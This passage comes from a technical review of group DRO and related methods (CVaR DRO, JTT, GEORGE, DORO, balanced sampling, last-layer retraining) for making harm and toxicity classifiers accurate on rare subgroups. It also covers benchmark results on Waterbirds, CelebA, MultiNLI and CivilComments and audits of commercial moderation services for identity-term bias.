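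Soma and colleagues describe the training as a game in which one player chooses parameters to lower the loss and the other chooses weights to raise it. The convergence proofs assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, so any local minimum is also global. This holds for a linear activation probe but not for a guard model. Under this assumption, Sagawa and colleagues prove that after *T* steps the expected gap to the best possible worst-group loss is at most *C*/√*T*, where *C* grows slightly faster than the number of subgroups. Soma and colleagues draw subgroups in proportion to their current weights, which reduces this growth to about the square root of the number of subgroups. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If a developer splits each of 20 harm categories by five input formats, doubling the resulting 100 subgroups would at least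 quadruple the steps needed under the first bound and at most double them under the second.

A set of fixed weights can sometimes do the same job. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, there are weights for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss. Finding those weights, however, requires solving the group DRO problem first. For other models, suitable weights may not exist at all. Here is a simplified version of their counterexample:

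| Classifier | Loss on subgroup 1 | Loss on subgroup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO selects C, whose worst loss is 0.6. But a developer who minimises a weighted average never selects C, because with any weights that sum to 1, either A or B has a weighted loss of at most 0.5.

### Networks that fit all their training data

If a network trained with ERM fits every training example, it is already close to optimal for group DRO. When the average training loss is ε, a subgroup that makes up a share *p* of the data has an average loss of at most ε/*p*, because its losses can't add up to more than the total. Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, and only 56 of them show waterbirds on land. If the average loss on the whole training set is 0.0001, the average loss on those 56 images is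 at most 0.0086.

Sagawa and colleagues confirmed this on Waterbirds and two other datasets. Networks trained to convergence with either method correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every subgroup but did far worse on new examples from the worst subgroup. A network can memorise 56 images while relying on the background for all the others. The theorems of Zhai and colleagues imply the same for very wide networks.

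The remedy is to keep the network from fitting every training example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a network that can't memorise the rare examples has to rely on features that determine the label. Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 penalty on Waterbirds from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0. The network could then no longer classify every training image correctly, and which images it got wrong depended on the objective. With ERM it classified only 36% of the worst subgroup's training images correctly, against 97.5% with group DRO. The strong penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this advantage carried over to new images.

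Early stopping works similarly, by ending training before the network has memorised the rare examples. It may be more useful for guard models than a stronger L2 penalty, because it helped the language model BERT on the sentence-pair dataset MultiNLI and the stronger penalty did not.

Even a regularised network does worse on new examples than on training examples, and the gap is usually largest for small subgroups. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, it was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest subgroup and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the gap to each subgroup's training loss:

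minimise over *f* the value of max over *g* of (*L_g*(*f*) + *C*/√*n_g*)

Here *n_g* is the number of training examples in the subgroup and *C* is a constant that the developer tunes. With *C* = 2, the adjustment is 0.2 for a subgroup of 100 examples and 0.02 for one of 10,000. If their training losses are 0.15 and 0.30, the adjusted values are 0.35 and 0.32, so training concentrates on the smaller subgroup even though its training loss is lower. The added term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it would make no difference in ERM, but in group DRO it affects which subgroup counts as the worst. If *C* is too large, the small subgroups improve but the large ones get worse.

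The developer must choose a strength or stopping time for each of the three remedies, normally by measuring worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Rare harms provide too few examples to measure this accuracy precisely.

### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO requires a subgroup label for every training example. A developer might have labels for harm categories but not for dialects, or might not know which distinctions matter. Three methods are meant to find the neglected examples without such labels, each relying on a different assumption.

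The first method uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. A subgroup that makes up at least α of the data can't have a higher average loss than this, because these examples have the highest average loss of any set at least that large. The developer therefore only has to assume a minimum subgroup size. But the method guards against high average loss on every set of examples of that size, including sets that correspond to no real group of users or kind of harm.

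CVaR is also hard to use at very low base rates. If a harm makes up 0.01% of the training data, α has to be 0.0001. About 90% of random batches of 1,000 examples would contain no example of the harm, so the highest loss in those batches would come from other kinds of examples.

An evaluator can use the same quantity to test a finished model. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) have the evaluator choose attributes such as age, race or prompt length, then estimate the highest average loss over any subpopulation of at least a given size that those attributes could define. The smallest size at which this loss is still acceptable is the model's certificate. They chose evaluation over training partly because training on this kind of objective doesn't scale to deep networks that overfit. A certificate of 2% would help check dialects, but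 it wouldn't cover a harm that makes up 0.01% of traffic.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose a simpler method, which they abbreviate to JTT. It has two stages:

1. Train a classifier with ERM for a limited time, and record the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a second classifier on all the data, with each recorded example repeated λ times.

Suppose a training set of 10,000 exchanges includes 10 examples of a rare harm, and the first classifier makes 100 errors, 8 of them on that harm. With λ = 50, the second training set has 14,900 examples. The rare harm accounts for 402 of these, so its share rises from 0.1% to 2.7%. The other 92 errors account for 4,600, or 31%.

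JTT relies on early errors being concentrated in the neglected subgroups. Liu and colleagues tested this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The worst subgroup made up 0.9% of the training comments but 7.8% of the errors, so over 90% of the comments that JTT repeated came from other subgroups. Still, the errors included 97% of the worst subgroup. On Waterbirds, they replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same subgroup, and the result barely changed. This suggests that JTT works as a rough way of labelling subgroups, and that the particular images it repeats matter little.

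The length of the first stage matters more. A classifier trained for too long may fit every training example, leaving no misclassified ones to repeat, while the errors of one trained too briefly are a poor guide to subgroup membership.

JTT and CVaR DRO both give more weight to examples with high losses, but JTT chooses its examples once, while CVaR DRO chooses them again at every step. On Waterbirds, CVaR DRO's selected set changed widely during training and sometimes contained as little as 20% of the worst subgroup. A plausible reason is that extra weight lowers an example's loss, which removes it from the set until its loss rises again. JTT performed worse when its errors were recomputed every 10 or 20 passes through the data. Liu and colleagues leave open why a fixed set works better.

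Both methods still need some subgroup labels. Liu and colleagues tuned both on a validation set with these labels, and worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when they tuned for average accuracy instead. A tenth of the original validation set was enough for JTT, but someone still had to define the subgroups in advance.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2022) presents GEORGE, a method that looks for subgroups in the network's internal features. GEORGE first trains a classifier with ERM, then clusters the activations of the layer before the output, separately within each class. For a harm classifier, the harmful examples might split into clusters for fraud, weapons and harassment. GEORGE then treats the clusters as subgroups to train a new classifier with group DRO and to select the final model.

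This approach assumes that neglected subgroups form separate clusters. Sohoni and colleagues partly justify this by noting that the classifier's output depends only on the features, so it would perform equally well on two subgroups whose features had identical distributions. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the subgroups are at least partly separable, and a larger gap implies more separation. Standard clustering algorithms still often missed small clusters, even clearly separate ones, so GEORGE divides the data into more clusters than seem necessary and discards the spurious ones. This probably would not recover a type of harm with only five training examples.

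Sohoni and colleagues also note that a subgroup can have high error because it is rare or because its examples resemble those of the other class. They construct a family of datasets in which rarity is the only problem. As the rare subgroups' share approaches zero, the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier approaches zero with ERM and 100% with group DRO. But no training objective can separate examples whose features are the same. For example, if a chemistry student and a poisoner send the same prompt, a classifier whose only input is the prompt must treat them alike.

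### Mislabelled examples also have high losses

A high loss can mean that the classifier is wrong or that the label is wrong. If a benign exchange is mislabelled as harmful and the classifier correctly gives it a 1% probability of harm, its loss is 4.6. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the classifier is right about nearly everything, CVaR DRO with α = 1% would train almost entirely on the mislabelled examples.

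Label errors can also mislead group DRO when they are concentrated in one subgroup. Suppose annotators misread a dialect, so that 20 of 100 exchanges in the subgroup "harmful, dialect A" are really benign. If the classifier gives those 20 a 1% probability of harm and is perfect on the other 80, the subgroup's average loss is still 0.92. If the other subgroups have losses of around 0.1, group DRO keeps increasing this subgroup's weight until the classifier gives higher scores to harmless exchanges in the dialect. The classifier would then block the dialect's speakers more often, although group DRO was meant to protect them.

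*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. CVaR DRO and a related method were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Removing 1,000 high-loss examples from the 5,049 in the training set made both methods accurate and stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels then harmed both considerably but ERM only slightly. The label flipping is the more convincing test, because removing the hardest fifth of a dataset probably also removes some difficult but correctly labelled examples.

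Their remedy, also called DORO, discards a fraction ε of the examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 1,000, ε = 1% and α = 10%, it ignores the 10 highest losses and trains on roughly the next 99. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst subgroup's loss on clean data is then at most the larger of two quantities. One is three times the loss that DORO minimises. The other is

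(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

where σ² is a bound on the average squared loss. For this second quantity to be smaller than σ, ε must be less than about α²/9. If the smallest subgroup makes up 1% of the data, that allows about one wrong label in 90,000, which is far cleaner than most moderation data. For very rare harms, then, the theorem guarantees little.

A more basic problem is that trimming could discard every example of a harm that the classifier fails to recognise. This could happen if the harm makes up 0.1% of the training data and DORO discards the 0.5% of examples with the highest loss. A labelling mistake and a rare harm can have the same loss, but a person who reads the example can often tell which it is. Developers could therefore have people review high-loss examples before giving them more weight.

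*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) treats errors in the training data separately from changes in later traffic. It allows an adversary to replace a fraction ε of the training examples, and it models later changes with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the examples to turn one dataset into another. This avoids the extra weight that CVaR gives to extreme examples. For convex losses, the problem is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the parameters. The method estimates the required averages in a way that limits the influence of corrupted examples, and the error grows only with √ε. The theorem covers generalised linear models, so it could apply to a linear activation probe but not to a fine-tuned guard model.

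### Known harms in a new mix

For harm detection, the guarantee is most useful when known harms become more or less common. In the earlier example, overall recall fell from 91% to under 58% when the rare harm grew to half of all cases. A classifier that caught 85% of both the common harms and the rare one would start with slightly lower recall, but its recall would stay at 85% for any mix of the two. Similarly, a classifier with the same false positive rate for every dialect would keep that rate if the mix of dialects changed.

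However, group DRO controls loss, and a bound on loss only weakly limits error rates. At a threshold of 0.5, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so a worst-group loss of 0.05 ensures only that the classifier misclassifies at most about 7% of any subgroup. If the false positive rate were 7% and the base rate 0.01%, precision would be only about 0.1%.

Group DRO also treats benign traffic like any other group. Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.01 on benign exchanges and 0.60 on a rare harm, while another has a loss of 0.50 on both. Group DRO selects the second, although its loss is fifty times as high on nearly all the traffic. A developer can raise the threshold after training to reduce false flags, but that works only if the classifier still ranks harmful exchanges above benign ones.

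The guarantee also assumes that each subgroup looks the same in deployment as it did in training. If people start to ask about explosives in code or in verse, their requests still belong to the "explosives" subgroup, but the training examples no longer represent it. Adaptive attackers cause this kind of change on purpose.

### A harm outside every mix

A new harm category can defeat a classifier that is almost perfect on every known subgroup. Consider a linear classifier with three yes-or-no features: *x*₁ for instructions about explosives, *x*₂ for harassment and *x*₃ for a scam script. The training data contain benign exchanges, explosives and harassment, but no scams. Training could produce the logit

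*z* = −5 + 10*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ + 0*x*₃

| Exchange | In training? | (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | Logit | Probability of harm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | yes | (0, 0, 0) | −5 | 0.7% | 0.007 |
| Explosives | yes | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| Harassment | yes | (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| Scam | no | (0, 0, 1) | −5 | 0.7% | 5.007 |

Worst-group accuracy on the training subgroups is 100%, and the loss on every mix of them is 0.007, but recall on scams is zero. Lowering the threshold doesn't help because scams get exactly the same score as benign exchanges.

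This is consistent with the guarantee. Group DRO protects against mixes of the three training subgroups, none of which contains scams, so a mix that includes scams falls outside the guarantee. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) describes the same limit in general terms, as a guarantee that covers mixtures of the source distributions.

More training wouldn't change the result either. The gradient for the weight on *x*₃ is proportional to *x*₃, which is zero in every training example, so the weight stays at its starting value of zero however the subgroups are weighted. An L2 penalty also keeps it at zero. CVaR DRO, JTT and GEORGE fail for the same reason, because they only change how much the existing examples count.

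A developer could try to protect against a larger set of distributions that includes exchanges with *x*₃ = 1. But without labelled examples, a worst-case method has to allow for such exchanges being either harmful or benign. It does best by assigning them a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 either way. Sagawa and colleagues warn more generally that very broad sets can produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for implausible traffic.

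Real classifiers may do better than this because different harms can share features. For example, a fourth feature, *x*₄, could be 1 whenever the text shows an intent to hurt someone, which is true of all three harms but not of benign exchanges. The classifier above still has a worst-group loss of 0.007. A classifier with *z* = −5 + 10*x*₄ has the same worst-group loss and also catches every scam. Group DRO could select either one.

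An L2 penalty makes the classifier put weight on the shared feature, *x*₄. With the constant fixed at −5, the smallest weights that still give both known harms a logit of 5 are 3.3 on *x*₁, 3.3 on *x*₂ and 6.7 on *x*₄. A scam then gets a logit of about 1.7, or an 84% probability of harm. Here the classifier detects the new harm because of the shared feature and the penalty, which are both equally available with ERM.

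Group DRO could still help indirectly if the known subgroups expose a shortcut. Liu and colleagues note that in toxicity data, comments that mention certain races or religions are more often toxic, so a classifier trained with ERM may treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. Harmless comments that mention a religion would then be one of the worst subgroups. Group DRO would push the classifier toward other features, such as hostility, which an unfamiliar kind of abuse might share. The guarantee doesn't ensure this, because a classifier could also lower its worst-group loss by learning a separate exception for each religion in the training data.

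## Experiments on standard datasets with labelled subgroups

Most experiments on worst-group accuracy use a few public datasets, mainly Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. All four have subgroup labels, so researchers can compare methods' accuracy on each subgroup using the same data. Group DRO usually achieves higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on them, but balancing the data achieves most of the gain. The gain also depends on whether the developer has labelled the right subgroups.

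### Four datasets and their misleading cues

In each dataset, some feature predicts the label in much of the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. Each subgroup is one combination of the label and that feature, and a classifier that relies on the feature does badly on the subgroups where the correlation fails.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Training examples | Smallest training subgroup |
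|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity (4.7%) |

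Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds so that 95% of the training birds of each type have the matching background. The cues in the other datasets are weaker. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, 7% of the sentence pairs have "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Of those pairs, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

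CivilComments is the closest of the four datasets to harm detection, and about 11% of its comments are toxic. Of the comments that mention any of eight identities, such as Muslim, black or female, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. Researchers usually train group DRO on four subgroups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of these identities. They test on 16 overlapping subgroups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each identity.

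### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, on the two image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI. The table gives the worst-group accuracy (%) on new examples, first for ERM and then for group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
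| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no improvement |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO had almost no advantage on CelebA or MultiNLI, as theory predicts for networks that fit nearly all their training data. On Waterbirds, its advantage was still 17 points, possibly because training ended before the effect of the subgroup weights faded.

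Strong regularisation helped group DRO a lot, but it made ERM much worse on the image datasets. The 79-point gap on Waterbirds with early stopping is therefore partly due to a bad setting for ERM. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the best settings for each method separately. Group DRO then led 91.4% to 63.7% on Waterbirds, 88.9% to 47.8% on CelebA and 77.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

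The same comparison included group-balanced sampling, which reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. Balancing the groups alone gave nearly nine-tenths of group DRO's gain over ERM on these image datasets, but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ERM.

The effect of balanced sampling also depends on regularisation. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that sampling blond men more often had little effect on CelebA with standard training, but worked as intended when they limited each example's influence on an update and added random noise. This technique, from privacy research, keeps accuracy on new examples close to accuracy on the training data.

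### Balanced data and last-layer retraining

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested balancing more thoroughly. They compared group DRO and JTT with group-balanced sampling and with undersampling, which cuts every subgroup to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, undersampling leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images. They also tried balancing only the classes, which requires no subgroup labels during training. They ran each method with 50 random combinations of settings, five times per combination.

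Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed even less. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction.
3. Undersample a held-out validation set until its subgroups are equal in size.
4. Fit a new last layer on this balanced set, with a penalty that removes unhelpful features.

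They repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting layers.

The next table compares worst-group accuracy across the three sets of experiments. The third column gives the number of subgroup labels each method needs on Waterbirds, including the 1,199 validation labels that researchers use to choose settings and stopping times.

| Method | Tested by | Subgroup labels, Waterbirds | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
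|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Kirichenko and colleagues | 0 | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| ERM | Sagawa and colleagues | 1,199 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 | – |
| ERM | Idrissi and colleagues | 1,199 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| JTT | Idrissi and colleagues | 1,199 | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Class-balanced sampling | Idrissi and colleagues | 1,199 | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | 1,199 | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
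| Group-balanced sampling | Sagawa and colleagues | 5,994 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 | – |
| Group-balanced sampling | Idrissi and colleagues | 5,994 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Undersampling by subgroup | Idrissi and colleagues | 5,994 | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 5,994 | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | – |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 5,994 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

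On MultiNLI, a method that uses only validation labels needs about 82,500 of them, and one that also uses training labels needs about 288,600.

ERM's results differ more between studies than the methods differ from each other within any one column of Idrissi and colleagues' results. On CelebA, ERM reached 48% in one study and 80% in Idrissi and colleagues' study, although both selected models by worst-group accuracy. ERM probably did better in the second study because Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings. With this wider search, group DRO's lead over ERM fell from 41 points to 7 on CelebA, and from 28 to under 2 on Waterbirds. Comparing a new method with a lightly tuned ERM baseline can therefore greatly exaggerate its benefit.

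Undersampling did well even though it discards more than 95% of the data on three of these datasets. It scored 89.1% on Waterbirds with 224 images, while group DRO scored 87.1% with all 4,795. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the extra data. A pretrained network may need only a few examples to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but a few may not be enough for it to recognize a subtle kind of harm.

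Undersampling also depended least on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularised models, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group-balanced sampling. This fits the theory that the effect of weighting examples fades in a network that fits all its training data, while removing examples changes the decision boundary. But undersampling by class alone reached a worst-group accuracy of only 51.2% on CivilComments, ten points below ERM, perhaps because discarding non-toxic comments at random leaves few from the rare subgroups.

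JTT averaged 74.1% across the four datasets, barely above ERM at 73.5% and below class-balanced sampling at 76.2%. The paper that introduced JTT reported better results on CelebA (81.1%) and MultiNLI (72.6%), so tuning may explain part of its low average here.

### The value of validation labels

Subgroup labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the methods' worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. Group DRO dropped from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM achieved with a labelled validation set. For a developer who can get only a few thousand subgroup labels, it probably makes sense to put them in the validation set first.

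Accuracy on the worst class may partly substitute for these labels when selecting models. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and health records, training more than 10,000 models. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy was surprisingly effective, even without any subgroup information. For a harm classifier, this means comparing each model's recall with the share of benign exchanges it does not flag, and choosing the model whose lower figure is highest. They also found that the algorithms improved subgroup performance under some kinds of shift but not others, and that worst-group accuracy trades off against other important metrics.

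Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has a labelled validation set should also train on it. Their method, last-layer retraining, had the best result on Waterbirds with a fifth of the labels that group DRO needs. However, Sagawa and colleagues had deliberately balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. It contains well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set, so last-layer retraining had more of the rarest examples to learn from. A validation set with the same proportions as the training data would have contained about 14 such birds.

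### What the networks had already learned

Last-layer retraining works because ERM networks often learn the right features but give them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave more weight to conflicting backgrounds.

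That network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test with networks trained from scratch on images that combined an easy cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, with a harder feature. In most cases, a new last layer could still recover the harder feature with high accuracy. It could not when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the harder feature was a photograph of a car or truck. Harm classifiers plausibly face the same risk. If every training example of some harm contains an obvious keyword, the classifier may never learn anything else about that harm, in which case reweighting its features afterwards can't help.

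### Objective or balanced exposure

The image results favour the explanation that the classifier just needs to see enough of each subgroup, in balanced proportions, over the explanation that the worst-group objective matters. Every form of subgroup balancing in the table came within about six points of group DRO, and some did better.

The MultiNLI results are the best evidence for the group DRO objective, which beat group-balanced sampling by 8 points in one study and 13 in the other. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the misleading cue affects so few pairs, though they didn't test this directly. If so, complete balance is too drastic, because undersampling keeps only about 9,000 of the 206,000 pairs to remove a mild correlation, whereas group DRO can adjust the weights only as far as necessary. Last-layer retraining on balanced data that the network had not already fitted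 also reached 74.7% on MultiNLI, closing about three-quarters of the gap between its own ERM baseline and group DRO.

On CivilComments, group DRO did slightly worse than balanced sampling, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Across the four datasets, balanced sampling seems to explain most of the gains, and the group DRO objective added a substantial improvement on only one. Neither method helps reliably without regularisation, unless the balancing is done by removing examples.

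Another problem for harm classifiers is that all these figures measure accuracy at a fixed threshold, so they can't distinguish a better ranking from a lower threshold. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Nearly 89% of the comments are non-toxic, so most of the new errors must be false flags. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might have had a similar effect. A classifier with 70% worst-group accuracy also still misses or wrongly flags 30% of some subgroup, whereas Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

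### Labels for the wrong subgroups

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer balances the wrong attribute. One of their four datasets contained 8,900 comments from CivilComments, in which they had created a correlation between toxicity and mentions of gender. They also labelled mentions of religion. The correlation held for 95% of comments in one religion subgroup and 80% in the other, and it was absent from the test data.

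ERM's accuracy fell from 88.6% on validation data that contained the correlation to 72.6% on the test data. On the validation data, accuracy differed by 9.5 points between the religion subgroups but by only 1.6 points between the gender subgroups. A developer going by the largest gap would have chosen to balance religion, even though gender was the misleading cue.

Defining subgroups by the attribute with the conspicuous gap (religion, in the comments) failed across all four datasets, and performed worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments. Group DRO and balanced sampling worked when the subgroups combined the label with the true cue, raising AUROC by more than 0.10 in the best cases. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so these gains reflect better ranking.

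Worst-group accuracy for the attribute with the conspicuous gap was higher after balancing the label and the true cue than after balancing that attribute. Averaged over group DRO and balanced sampling, balancing the attribute changed its worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 69.4%. Balancing the label and the true cue raised it to 77.9%, and balancing all three raised it to 79.2%.

This is because both religion subgroups contain the correlation between gender and toxicity, so reweighting them can't remove it. The experiment also put religion at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the training data already had equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments in each religion subgroup, so balancing them didn't change the proportions. Alloula and colleagues tuned the training settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, which may understate how well group DRO can perform.

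JTT was also sensitive to the choice. On the comments, its AUROC was 0.831 when Alloula and colleagues selected models using toxicity and gender, and 0.786 when they used toxicity and religion. ERM scored 0.805.

Imperfect labels for the right attribute are much less of a problem. Group DRO and balanced sampling lost little when up to 10% of the subgroup labels were wrong, and splitting subgroups more finely made no significant difference. Sagawa and colleagues had found a similar result on CelebA when they replaced gender with a related label, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO trained on the resulting 64 subgroups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four subgroups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the true labels and 37.8% for ERM.

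If a harm classifier performs badly on one language, for example, the developer should look for a cause before balancing by language. Perhaps the harmful training examples in that language are all short, or all about one topic. If so, balancing by length or topic could help more.

### Shifts outside the labelled subgroups

The standard test sets contain the same subgroups as the training data, so they measure performance on a new mix of known cases. Kirichenko and colleagues tested slightly beyond known cases with networks trained on ImageNet. They retrained the last layer on photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds, none of them paintings, then tested the networks on objects pasted onto paintings. Accuracy improved significantly on this test, but only slightly on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions where the background isn't the main change.

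In that experiment, the gain carried over to new versions of the same misleading cue but barely to a different kind of shift. Similarly, a harm classifier that has learned to ignore mentions of eight identities might also ignore a ninth, but we have much less reason to expect it to recognise a new kind of scam.

Worst-group accuracy can also miss failures within the existing data, because it covers only labelled subgroups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm for finding failures in unlabelled subgroups. It searches a validation set for examples that have high losses and resemble one another, as measured with a pretrained network. On a benchmark with known failures, an average of 61% of the top ten examples it returned for rare subgroups came from the failing subgroup, compared with 52.5% for the best earlier method. That is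 accurate enough to give a human reviewer a useful lead, but the algorithm can find only failures that already appear in the validation set.

The text results above also all come from BERT, which is far smaller than most guard models. A larger model may start with better features, which would make balancing the last layer more attractive, but it can memorise rare examples more easily. Nobody wrote the test comments to evade these classifiers, as an adaptive attacker would.

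## Experiments on toxicity and safety filters across identity groups and dialects

Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text from or about some groups much more often than other harmless text. Dixon and colleagues documented this for identity terms in 2018. People who post abuse online often name the group they are attacking, so a word like "gay" appears mostly in toxic training examples. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of African American English also correlate with hate-speech labels. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) attributes the bias against the dialect partly to the annotators who labelled the data.

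Audits show that finished products still have these biases. In experiments, balanced training has reduced some of them but has sometimes made scores less reliable.

### Commercial moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The table gives the false positive and then the false negative rates (%) on three of their four datasets. HateXplain contains short social media posts with explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains mostly implied stereotypes.

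| Service | CivilComments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

Every service wrongly flagged at least 41% of the benign posts in HateXplain, and three of the five missed at least 42% of the hateful items in SBIC. Perspective's AUROC was 0.97 on CivilComments but only 0.70 on HateXplain and 0.74 on SBIC. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that develops Perspective, also published CivilComments.

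Some of the errors come from the threshold. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of implicit hate speech, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements but wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others. Its AUROC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements but also wrongly flagged more of the others.

Error rates also differed between groups. ToxiGen included 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. A gap like this could arise because the statements about one group are harder to judge, so Hartmann and colleagues replaced only the identity term in each sentence, for example swapping a minority for the corresponding majority. All five services gave higher scores to sentences with LGBTQIA+ terms. The average difference for "gay" was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people usually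 got slightly lower scores than "white", which fits the high miss rates for hate against Latino people.

The training data probably explain much of this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms used in this test were labeled hate speech. A classifier trained on similar data would probably learn to treat those terms as evidence of hate speech.

Hartmann and colleagues also read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. They judged that the labels were wrong for 2% to 13% of the false positives and 7% to 12% of the false negatives, depending on the service. Such errors are a problem for group DRO, which can treat a badly labelled subgroup as a hard one.

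These figures may be out of date, as the services could have changed since 2024. The test sets were roughly half hateful. For CivilComments and ToxiGen, they included only items on which all annotators agreed, so real traffic would contain more ambiguous cases. Because the companies disclose little about training, the audit can't show whether reweighting or group DRO would have helped.

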